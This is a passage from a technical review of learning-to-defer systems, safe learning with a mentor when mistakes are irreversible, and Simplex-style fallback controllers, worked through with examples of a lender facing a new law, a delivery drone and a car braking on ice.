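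The method also assumes that the correct answers don't change, so it updates its estimate of the person's error rate but not the classifier's. After the new law, this could make the system keep files it should defer. The law makes the affected category harder, and feedback from deferred files would show the officers' error rate there rising from 8 to 25 per cent. The system would compare that with its old estimate of 5 per cent for the classifier and keep those files, although the classifier is now wrong on 60 per cent of them.

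Another problem is that the system observes whether the person was right only on the cases it defers. If the officers do badly in December and the system stops deferring to them, it will have no record of their improvement after a training course in January. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case just to gather feedback. These deferrals are like the forced queries that give a KWIK learner feedback, and they have a similar drawback.

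### Several people, not always available

Dang and colleagues build exploration into a system that learns while it works. At each step, the system receives a case and a list of available people, then either answers itself or picks one of them to answer. It gets feedback only on whether the chosen answer was right, not on what the others would have said. It usually takes the option with the highest score, but at step t it chooses at random with probability t^(−1/3), capped at one half.

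The first million decisions would then include about 15,000 random choices. For a lender with three loan officers, the options are "grant", "refuse" and the three officers, so the system would grant or refuse about 6,000 applications at random, which few lenders could defend. A lender could restrict the random choices to the officers, but the proof covers only the original scheme. The rate of random choices also falls over time, reaching 1 per cent by the millionth decision, so a system that has run for years without a change takes longer to detect one.

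The main theorem limits regret against the best fixed deferral strategy to the order of T^(2/3) over T decisions, so the average regret per decision tends to zero as T grows. The theorem allows the inputs, the people's skills and availability, and the chances of each answer being correct to vary over time. However, it requires one strategy in the class to be essentially optimal at every step. This is hard to satisfy after a new law, when the same file requires a different decision and nothing in it indicates which law applies. Adding the date to the file would help only if a simple formula that includes the date could express both the old rule and the new one.

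In the most demanding experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert began with perfect knowledge of two categories and guessed on the others. Their knowledge then shifted to different categories, while their availability varied at random. The system's accuracy rose during this drift, and the experts it consulted were usually right on the articles it sent them. However, the drift was slow, and the correct category of an article never changed.

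A separate comparison with fixed experts tested a learned deferral system against a baseline on classifying grainy versions of the small photographs. The experts were three groups of human annotators, and the researchers had added errors to each group's answers outside its special subjects, so that each group was right on about 44 per cent of all images. The baseline used the classifier when its confidence was at least 50 per cent and otherwise picked an available group at random. The learned system was right on 65.2 per cent of images and the baseline on 61.5 per cent. One group was right on 80 per cent of the images it received from the learned system, but on only 35 per cent of those it received from the baseline. The gain came both from matching images to groups and from deferring far more often, since the learned system deferred about 95 per cent of images and the baseline about 55 per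 cent. The penalty for consulting a group was only 0.05 in this test, and a lender whose officers need an hour per file would want to defer far less often.

### A person the system has never met

Hospitals and banks also hire new staff, and a system trained on one person's answers can't estimate how well the next person will do. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train the rejector on many people's decisions so that it can judge a newcomer from a small set of cases that person has already decided. The set contained 50 cases for photographs and traffic signs and 140 for skin lesions. A network condenses these cases into a description of the person. One version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one, since someone who is poor overall may still be good at that kind of case.

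In a small simulation, the classifier could do no better than chance on one group of cases, and the available expert was right 1, 80 or 95 per cent of the time. A system trained on the average expert deferred the same cases whoever was available, so it deferred too much to the worst expert and too little to the best. The adaptive system deferred nothing to the worst expert and the whole difficult group to the best. On the image tasks, which also used simulated experts, its advantage was largest when the experts had different specialities and narrowed as they became more alike. When it had no past cases for a person, it made nearly 99 per cent of decisions itself. Tailor and colleagues regard this as the safe choice. That is reasonable while the classifier is reliable, but not after a rule change.

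The method doesn't cover people who change after training, which the paper leaves to future work. Still, a short test of this kind is close to what the lender needs. Each officer could decide 50 applications under the new law, with a lawyer supplying the correct answers. If an officer gets a quarter wrong, their true error rate probably lies between 13 and 37 per cent, well below the classifier's 60. All 50 applications should come from the affected category. A random selection would include only about ten from that category, and the range would widen to between almost zero and about 50 per cent. The lawyer's answers would also show how often the classifier is wrong on the same files, which the lender has to know before it can compare it with the officers.

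### How people decide the cases they receive

These experiments simulate the person or reuse answers that people gave outside any deferral system. In real use, people know that a machine has passed them the case, and they may see what it would have answered.

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested delegation with 196 participants. People performed better and were more satisfied with the task when an AI model chose which cases to give them, whether or not they knew it was doing so. The researchers attribute this to participants' greater confidence in their own ability.

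*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) reports another experiment, on the wording of the handover. Participants judged wildlife images that a selective system had deferred. The experiment varied whether they were told of the deferral and whether they saw the system's prediction. Accuracy improved significantly when people were told of the deferral but did not see the prediction. A plausible reason is that people look harder when they know the system has deferred, while a low-confidence prediction can mislead them. The two studies differ on whether knowing about a deferral matters, but they used different tasks and messages, so there is no reason to expect the same effect everywhere. The correct answers never changed in either study, so neither tests how people cope when they have to unlearn a rule.

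Evidence from professional decisions is less encouraging about human judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better. The study used existing decisions rather than a controlled experiment. The judges also chose which recommendations to override, whereas a deferral system chooses the cases where it expects the person to do better, so the result doesn't carry over directly. It suggests that the lender should measure each officer's performance separately, because the average may describe few of them.

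### Showing the prediction with a warning

There is a case for letting the reviewer see an uncertain prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to handle such predictions when a person makes the final decision. Under "selective abstention", the system withholds the prediction and the person decides alone. Under "selective friction", the person sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones.

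Both use the entropy of the prediction as the trigger. If p is the estimated probability of one of two answers, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and rises to 1 when p is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the system intervenes whenever p is between about 0.24 and 0.76.

One argument against withholding a classifier's uncertain predictions from loan officers is that it affects some groups more than others. Lenders often have less data on groups they served badly in the past, so the classifier tends to be less certain about applicants from those groups. Withholding sends more of these applicants into a slower process that depends more on the individual officer. Two people with similar finances can then be treated differently because the training data contained fewer people like one of them. Another argument is that even an uncertain prediction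 may help the officer with a borderline case.

Under the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A court would ask whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. Sargeant and colleagues argue that friction is such an alternative, because everyone goes through the same process and the officer still has the prediction. They conclude that friction is legally preferable, but leave open whether it leads to better decisions.

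An officer may read a flag that the classifier is unsure as a mark against the applicant, and refuse someone whom the classifier, with some doubt, would have accepted. He may also ignore the flag. In *State v Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing, provided that written warnings about its limits accompanied it. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and the score they have just seen influences them anyway. The wildlife experiment is also evidence against showing the prediction, at least where accuracy is the only aim.

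A more basic defect is that the flag can miss files affected by a rule change. The classifier gives the applicant with the steady job a 99 per cent chance of "grant", an entropy of only 0.08. Her file therefore reaches the officer with a confident prediction and no flag, which may reassure him. To flag such files, the lender needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the classifier's uncertainty, such as errors found in random checks or a lawyer's list of the categories that the directive affects.

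Even with a suitable trigger, the prediction on those files reflects the old law. If an officer working alone is wrong on 25 per cent of the affected files, and simply adopts the prediction one time in three when he sees it, showing it to him raises his error rate on them to about 37 per cent and the error rate over all applications from 9 to about 11 per cent. Withholding the prediction is therefore better for these files, while a warning may be enough for files that are merely unusual. If the lender wants the officer to see every prediction, it can ask him to record his own decision first. It can also replace the yellow flag with a more useful warning, which states that the affordability standard changed on 20 November 2026 and that the classifier learned from older files.

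## Can an agent learn safely when mistakes cannot be undone?

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try an action to find out whether it is harmful, so it discovers permanent harm only after causing it. The lender can survive a few hundred wrong decisions while it finds out that the law has changed, but a surgical robot's first mistake may kill the patient.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a minimal version of this difficulty, which they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to a state that gives 0 forever, and the agent cannot leave either state.

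Suppose the agent picks action 1 with probability p. It ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p if action 1 leads to Heaven, and with probability p if action 2 does. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so no strategy can guarantee a better than even chance of reaching Heaven. A longer run doesn't help, because the first action determines where the agent ends up.

Most learning theory assumes the problem away. Some results require that the agent can get from any state to any other, and others that the environment resets after each attempt. A less obvious way is to measure regret only from wherever the agent now is. By that standard an agent in Hell performs perfectly, since no action there is better than any other. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, adds that algorithms with this kind of guarantee eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore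 at random. (A trap is a state that permanently costs the agent reward.)

To do better, the agent needs information it can get without trial and error. A mentor could demonstrate the right action, or the agent could know in advance that one option is safe.

### Multiplying the chances

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) sets out the mentor model. For example, a delivery drone might have to choose between a route through a valley and one over a ridge, with an experienced pilot as the mentor it can ask. The input x describes the situation, such as the wind speed. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids a catastrophe on this step, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs over all steps is the chance of completing the run without a catastrophe.

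A product is much harder to keep high than an average. A drone with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each flight has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 flights. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving all 1,000, it needs about a 99.999 per cent chance on each one.

Regret here is the pilot's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. It has to approach zero as the planned number of steps, T, grows, whereas in ordinary learning theory only the average regret per step has to. The share of steps on which the agent asks the pilot must also approach zero. The agent never observes the payoffs, since nobody sees the probability of a crash, only whether one occurred. It learns only what the pilot would do.

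The guarantee therefore depends on how safely the mentor acts. Plaut and colleagues (2024) suggest that if an application has no mentor whose actions are almost always safe, it may be better not to build it.

### Borrowing answers from similar situations

The agent will rarely see exactly the same situation twice, so it has to reuse the pilot's answers in similar ones. The assumption that allows this is called local generalisation. If π(x) is the pilot's action in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′,

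|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them and L is a constant. In words, using the pilot's answer from a nearby situation costs little safety, and the possible cost grows in proportion to the distance.

Whether this holds depends on how the designers represent situations as numbers. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded only the size would violate the assumption, and a better description would put the two cases far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the full description, but it needs the exact distance from the present situation to the nearest relevant one on record.

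Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that if the pilot's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and chooses the safe action in each section independently. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess adds, on average, a one in 40,000 chance of catastrophe. Together they leave the agent about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe, which the pilot would have been certain to avoid.

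The agent therefore also has to know a limited class of policies that includes the pilot's. The class must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes can be undone. A class is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that even the best learner can be forced to make when it sees the right answer after every case. This number is at most ten for a class of 1,024 policies.

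### Few mistakes, each of them cheap

The algorithm adds a check for unfamiliar situations to an ordinary learner.

1. The ordinary learner predicts the pilot's action.
2. The agent finds the nearest situation on record in which the pilot took that same action.
3. If it is farther away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the pilot, does what the pilot says and records the answer.
4. Otherwise it carries out the prediction.

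On a small random share of steps, the agent also asks the pilot in order to correct the ordinary learner.

The ordinary learner keeps the number of mistakes small, and the check limits the harm from each one. A mistake can only happen in step 4, where the pilot took the same action within a distance of ε, so it reduces safety by at most L × ε.

Suppose the agent has 100 million decisions to make, its inputs are single numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1 and there are 1,024 candidate policies. The formulas in the 2025 paper then set ε at 0.0001 and the random questions at 1 per cent of steps. Like the lawyer's random checks, these questions catch one mistake in 100 on average. The agent needs at most ten corrections, so it makes at most about 1,000 mistakes. At 0.0001 each, these mistakes lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 10 percentage points.

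The agent asks about a million questions at random. The check for unfamiliar situations adds few, because when the predicted action is correct, the check triggers a question only if the situation is more than ε from every earlier record of that action. With two actions, at most about 20,000 such records fit between 0 and 1. The check's other questions come from the roughly 1,000 wrong predictions.

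Ten percentage points is a lot to lose in a high-stakes task, and with these settings, reducing the loss to one point takes 10,000 times as many decisions. A designer could get the same reduction by having the agent ask for help ten times as often.

The number of dimensions matters more. If n numbers describe each situation, the number of questions grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, an agent with ten numbers per situation would ask on roughly 43 per cent of its 100 million steps, and would need about 10⁴⁴ steps before the share fell to 1 per cent. Plaut and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from a set of existing demonstrations could improve these figures.

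### From avoiding disaster to earning reward

A drone that never crashes may still fail to make any deliveries. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in an environment with traps. It defines regret as the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same start, minus the agent's total reward. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is T − 1, nearly the largest possible.

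The same algorithm works if local generalisation also holds for where an action leads, meaning that taking the pilot's action from a nearby state gives nearly the same probabilities for the next state. Plaut and colleagues divide the regret into two parts. The first comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, and the second from ending up in worse states than the mentor. A bad action can at most ruin every later step, which multiplies the loss from it by about T. The regret is therefore at most T + 1 times the bound on the loss of safety. With the figures above, the agent gives up at most about 10 per cent of the largest possible reward, and this share shrinks as T grows.

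### Two earlier agents with mentors

Kosoy's delegative agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it delegates the step to the advisor.

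In Heaven or Hell, the list has two hypotheses. Under the first, the advisor never takes action 2, and under the second it never takes action 1. As far as the agent knows, either action could be a trap, so it delegates. The advisor's choice shows which hypothesis is true, and the agent can then act alone.

This agent can eventually do much better than its advisor, because the advisor only has to avoid traps and occasionally choose well. If the agent's planning horizon is 10,000 times as long, the bound on its average regret falls to a tenth, while the bound on delegations grows only tenfold. But the proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

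*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows far more general environments, including ones whose behaviour depends on their entire history. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. It considers only the most probable models, enough to cover a share β of its total belief, say 95 per cent, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among them. It defers to a mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better than this worst case, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

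Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of deferring approaches zero. The agent will also probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers never thought of that event. The proof pairs the true model of the world with a second model that makes identical predictions until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Because observations before the event cannot distinguish them, the second model stays among those the agent considers if β is high enough. Any action that would cause the event therefore has a worst-case reward of zero. If the second model starts with a thousandth of the agent's belief, a β of 99.999 per cent limits the risk to 1 per cent.

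However, nobody could run this agent with a large class of models, and the performance results don't cover how long it takes.

### A safe default without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or too slow. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. Its model is a contextual bandit, a series of separate decisions in which the agent observes a situation, chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. In each situation, the agent can commit, which means following a policy it has already trained, or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero and doesn't reveal what reward committing would have given. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit.

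Two assumptions make cautious learning possible. The reward for committing is positive at one fully familiar point, labeled x = 0, and it changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. Any loss from committing is therefore at most L times the distance from the familiar point.

The agent explores only within a radius of ln T and abstains everywhere else. It divides the region inside the radius into small bins and keeps an average of the rewards in each. It commits in a bin until the evidence shows that doing so loses reward, and then abandons that bin permanently.

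A longer run allows a larger radius because it gives the agent more time to make up for a loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is absolutely irreparable, since the agent can make up for any finite loss if T is large enough. The model therefore has no traps like Hell.

The assumptions don't help if every situation is far from the familiar point. If every x lies at distance T from that point, a single trial could lose about L × T, while never trying could forgo a reward of 1 on each of T decisions. Either loss is proportional to the total reward available, so no algorithm can guarantee that average regret approaches zero.

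### A drone in the wind

In a one-dimensional example of the algorithm, the drone now has a single route and no pilot. It makes 1,000 decisions, and x is the wind along the route in metres per second, positive for a headwind and negative for a tailwind. The reward for flying is 1 in still air and falls by 0.25 for each metre per second of wind, so it reaches zero at 4 m/s. The algorithm is told that the reward changes by at most 0.25 per metre per second, but not the wind speed at which the reward reaches zero.

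The radius is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 m/s. Given the information available to the drone, a flight at the edge of this radius could lose at most the value of about 1.7 deliveries, while a flight in a 40 m/s gale could lose the value of ten. The bin-width formula gives 0.1 m/s, so there are 140 bins.

A bin counts as harmful when its average reward, plus a margin for chance and a small allowance for differences within the bin, is below zero. The margin for chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flights. If rewards vary by about 0.1 from flight to flight, this margin is 0.78 after one flight and 0.45 after three, using a standard choice of constant.

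| Wind | Average reward for flying | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.1 m/s | 0.49 | Flies every time |
| 4.2 to 4.3 m/s | −0.06 | Keeps flying at a small loss, as it would need over 400 flights to be sure |
| 6.0 to 6.1 m/s | −0.51 | Flies three times, then stops for good |
| 8.0 to 8.1 m/s | −1.01 | Never flies |

In one dimension, the bound on regret grows as T^(2/3) × (ln T)², plus T times the probability of a wind outside the radius. For this drone, with the hidden constant set to 1, the first term is about 1,240. Staying on the ground for all 1,000 decisions would give a regret of at most 1,000, so the bound is uninformative over a run this short. The first term falls below the number of decisions only after about 12,000 decisions. Both assumptions also concern differences between situations at a given time, and the model treats the reward for each situation as fixed.

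### A power line across the valley

The first drone, which can ask a pilot, has learned that the pilot takes the valley route in winds below 5 m/s and the ridge route in stronger winds. A power company then strings a line across the valley that the drone's sensors can't detect. The drone has a record of the pilot choosing the valley in a 3 m/s wind. When the wind is 3 m/s again, the distance to that record is zero, so the drone flies into the line without asking.

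This doesn't contradict the theorem. If the pilot has heard about the line and now takes the ridge, the mentor's policy has changed, and the theorem assumes a fixed policy. If the pilot hasn't heard, he would have crashed too, so the drone has no regret relative to him.

In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues allow payoffs to change over time but note that a fixed mentor and local generalisation limit how much they can change. In this example, the pilot chooses the valley just below 5 m/s and the ridge just above it, so local generalisation requires the two routes to be about equally safe at 5 m/s at all times. A line that makes the valley deadly in every wind violates this requirement.

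The random questions don't prevent the crash either. At one question per 100 decisions, the drone has a 1 per cent chance of asking on the first dangerous flight. Even then, it would crash under the 2025 algorithm, because in a familiar situation it acts on its own prediction and uses the pilot's answer only to learn. If the drone survived, learning would still be slow. One version of the algorithm reduces a candidate policy's weight by the same factor each time its choice differs from the pilot's. After 1,000 answers favouring the valley, it takes about 1,000 favouring the ridge before the ridge policy's weight catches up.

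Like the KWIK learner, Kosoy's agent may discard a hypothesis that would later be right. Its hypotheses describe environments with fixed rules, and it discards any whose probability falls too low.

Cohen and Hutter point out that in a changing environment, an action the mentor once took in some state may no longer be safe there. Their agent can consider models in which the rules change on a certain date, but it can't know the date. Suppose it assigns 99 per cent probability to a world where the valley stays safe, and divides the rest equally among 10,000 possible dates for the power line. Until the line appears, the agent's flights are equally consistent with the unchanged world and with any later date. If β is 95 per cent, the agent considers only the unchanged world and flies into the line. If β is 99.99 per cent, it also considers about 99 per cent of the dates, so on most days its worst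 case includes a new line that morning. It then avoids the valley or leaves the flight to the pilot nearly every day, which amounts to constant supervision.

### What a mentor model would need

The drone could also treat the date as part of the situation, so that an old answer counts as distant and it asks again. If it recognises 50 kinds of wind and answers expire after 30 days, the pilot has to answer about 600 questions a year. This number never falls, so the drone doesn't become self-sufficient. As with the KWIK learner's scheduled restarts, old answers stay in use after a sudden change for half the interval on average, which here is 15 days.

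The pilot could also contact the drone when something changes. In the algorithms above, the agent always starts the exchange, although the person may hear of a power line or a new law first. The pilot could send a notice marking every valley answer as expired, so that the drone would ask before its next flight there. The pilot would need to know which records the change affects. Cohen and Hutter raise a related concern about mentors who are supposed to step in, since a person may avoid a disaster by habit without being able to recognise the actions that lead to it.

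Near misses are a third source of evidence. Plaut proposes studying how agents could learn from close calls, such as a car that comes within inches of a collision. A drone that passed just under the line could treat its valley records as unreliable. But he notes that assumptions like local generalisation don't describe close calls well, because a near miss and a crash are very similar situations with completely different results. The mentor algorithms would also need to change, since they learn only from the mentor's answers and ignore what happens after an action.

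### What the abstaining agent would need

The drone without a pilot observes the result of each flight, so it can notice some changes. Suppose that halfway through its 1,000 decisions, heavier parcels lower the reward by 1 in every wind. In the bin at 2 m/s, flying now loses about 0.5. If the drone has already made 20 good flights there, it will take 33 bad ones to lower the average enough to stop it. In a new bin with the same losses, three would be enough. At the same rate, the drone will make only about 20 more flights in the 2 m/s bin, so it will keep flying there at a loss until the end.

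Like any learner that gets feedback only when it acts, the drone can't detect improvements in the bins it has abandoned. For example, if stronger motors made flying in a 6 m/s wind worthwhile, the drone wouldn't find out, because it no longer flies in that wind.

The worst case is a power line across the drone's only route. Suppose a crash loses as much as 50 deliveries earn. The calculation that limited losses to 1.7 assumed that flying in still air is worthwhile, which is no longer true. The drone would abandon a bin after one crash there, but each bin has its own average, so it would still fly in the others and could crash once in each of the 140 bins. Liaw and Plaut mention sharing information between neighbouring bins as a possible improvement and leave drifting inputs to future work.

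A limit on how fast rewards can change would help with gradual changes, because the drone could widen its margin as its observations age. If rewards change by at most 0.001 per decision, the drone could try the abandoned bin at 6 m/s again after about 40 decisions. Each new trial loses half a delivery if nothing has improved, so the designers would have to decide how many to allow.

If the change is sudden, a rule that grounds the drone in all winds after one loss larger than the model allows would reduce the number of possible crashes from 140 to one. Preventing that one requires a warning from outside. Even then, the drone is safe only if staying on the ground still causes no loss, which the model assumes from the start.

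## What makes a fallback policy safe, and when does it stop being safe?

Engineers who build vehicles and medical devices can seldom assume that a default is harmless, as the model for the drone without a pilot does, so they try to prove it. They have to specify which states the fallback policy can safely take over from, because full braking can't stop a fast-moving car in time if it is a metre from a wall.

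### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and others devised so that engineers could try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. Its backup is a simpler controller that its designers have proved will keep the system safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states. A monitor checks every action the first controller proposes and switches to the backup before the system can leave that set.

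Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) give the exact condition in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows action a in state s, let β(s) be the safe controller's action, and let U be the set of unsafe states, such as collisions. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that contains nothing from U and that the system never leaves under the safe controller, so if s is in R, f(s, β(s)) is too. The monitor must switch to the safe controller whenever f(s, a) would fall outside R.

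If the system starts in R, it stays in R, because the monitor only allows actions that lead to another state in R and the safe controller only takes such actions. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state, however badly the neural network performs. This holds without any estimate of the network's confidence or knowledge of its training data.

For a vehicle whose safe controller only brakes, the recoverable region depends on the braking distance v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration. Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and a deceleration of 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.2 m to stop from full speed. The rover must also stay 0.2 m away from every obstacle, and the designers add 0.01 m for gaps between its distance sensors. At full speed, the monitor therefore switches to the safe controller if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41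 m of an obstacle.

### Retraining the learned controller

In the original design, the safe controller keeps control until a person re-enables the other controller. Phan and colleagues' variant, Neural Simplex, retrains the neural controller while the safe controller is in charge, then switches back automatically. During retraining, the neural controller keeps proposing actions, but they are not carried out. A model of the system calculates where each action would have led, and training gives a large negative reward to any action that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region.

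The negative reward was essential. A test on balancing an upright pole compared it with the more obvious method, in which a filter replaces each bad action with a safe one and the controller trains on the replacement. After a million training steps, controllers trained on replacements still proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while controllers trained with the negative reward never did. A controller that trains only on corrected actions gets no examples of what it should avoid.

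The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the monitor intervened in 456 of those runs. The safe controller drove the rover for about 71,000 steps, each of which gave one retraining update. The researchers then tested the neural controller without the monitor on 1,000 new runs. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8, and increased the number in which it reached its target from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrates on the situations the rover actually gets into.

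The other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes. The researchers deliberately undertrained its controller. On its own, the controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 retraining updates, it no longer did so in any run.

Phan and colleagues mention that a pancreas controller can perform poorly when the patient no longer matches the model used in training. Such a change in dynamics would affect more than the neural controller. The monitor uses a model of the patient to decide which states are recoverable, and retraining uses one to calculate what each proposed dose would have done. If those models are also out of date, retraining adapts the controller to the patient's old dynamics. The paper leaves differences between the model and the real system to future work.

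### Checking the fallback while the system runs

Proving in advance that a safe controller works can be very difficult, especially for systems with complicated dynamics. The Black-Box Simplex architecture, which Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaces that proof with checks during operation. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.) Each step works as follows:

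1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. A second controller extends it into a complete plan that begins with that command and should end somewhere safe, such as at the side of the road.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the system would stay safe throughout, and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever, the monitor stores the plan in place of the old one.
4. If the new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the rest of the old plan.
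5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan.

The stored plan is always safe from the current state, because the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan. If both controllers fail at once, the system follows the last plan that passed the monitor's check, so neither controller has to be reliable.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 aircraft that fly towards each other from points on a circle. Neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart generated the backup plans. When the networks controlled three aircraft directly, two came within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the checks, which required 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the checked version kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The checks also reduced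 unnecessary detours. Four aircraft were safe either way, but the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart, while the checked version kept them 1,600 feet apart.

A margin of half a foot over the requirement is enough in a simulation, where the monitor can predict the flight paths almost perfectly. For real aircraft, the monitor can check a range of possible outcomes instead of a single one. In a test with seven robots, it allowed for small random errors in every position and velocity at every step, and the calculation took about two milliseconds. This protects against any change within the allowed range. Beyond that, the method needs an accurate model of the system. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this a heavy burden, because proofs made in advance also need an accurate model. The comparison is fair, but it means neither design covers a change in the dynamics that the designers left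 out of the model.

### Switching back

If the monitor returned control as soon as the system was back inside the recoverable region, the learned controller might push it out again at the next step. The system would then alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which can make it unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Designers prevent this by making the condition for switching back to the learned controller stricter than the condition for switching away from it.

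The rover's monitor takes control away at 0.41 m from an obstacle when the rover is at full speed, but returns it only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The rover needs five steps at top speed to cover the extra 0.4 m, so several steps must pass before another switch. For the pancreas, the monitor simulates the neural controller ten steps ahead and returns control only if no switch would occur in that time.

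Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a physical version with a pendulum that a motor keeps upright. They combine the pendulum's angles and speeds into one index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The safe controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. The researchers warn that an error in the model could make an unrecoverable state look safe, so they repeatedly sampled the edge of the region while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no such state. A larger change, such as a heavier pendulum, would need a new check.

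A minimum waiting time is another option. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, use one for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. They ran about 1.2 million simulations of the safe controller from different starting positions. Within the region they judged recoverable, it needed at most 12.45 seconds to bring the robot back to the path, so the monitor always waits that long before it switches back. (The wait also slows the robot down, a cost that belongs to a later section.)

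The same simulations suggested that the robot would stay within 0.681 m of its path after a switch. In the evaluation, a badly trained controller running alone strayed 2.75 m on a square course. Under the monitor, the largest deviation was 0.936 m, which met the 1 m requirement but exceeded the predicted limit. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the course's sharp corners, which their simulations hadn't covered. The robot's dynamics hadn't changed, so a shift in inputs alone was enough to invalidate the limit. The robot stayed within 1 m only because the designers had left room for error.

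### A fallback on ice

Now suppose the dynamics do change. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its safe controller brakes at 8 m/s². The stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m, so the monitor lets the learned controller drive until an obstacle is about 25 m away. Then the road freezes, and the tyres can provide only 2 m/s² of deceleration.

| | Dry road | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | 8 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
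| Stopping distance from 20 m/s | 25 m | 100 m |
| Speed after 25 m of braking | 0 | 17.3 m/s |
| Highest speed that allows a stop within 25 m | 20 m/s | 10 m/s |

The monitor still switches at 25 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 62 km/h. The safe controller brakes as hard as it can, and the monitor applies its condition correctly, but that condition holds only for a dry road. At this speed, the monitor wrongly treats every distance between 25 and 100 m as recoverable.

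Detecting the ice quickly isn't always enough either. If the car reaches the frozen stretch 60 m before the obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at 12.6 m/s even if it brakes at once. The ice has turned a recoverable state into an unrecoverable one, and no switching rule can prevent that unless it has slowed the car down beforehand.

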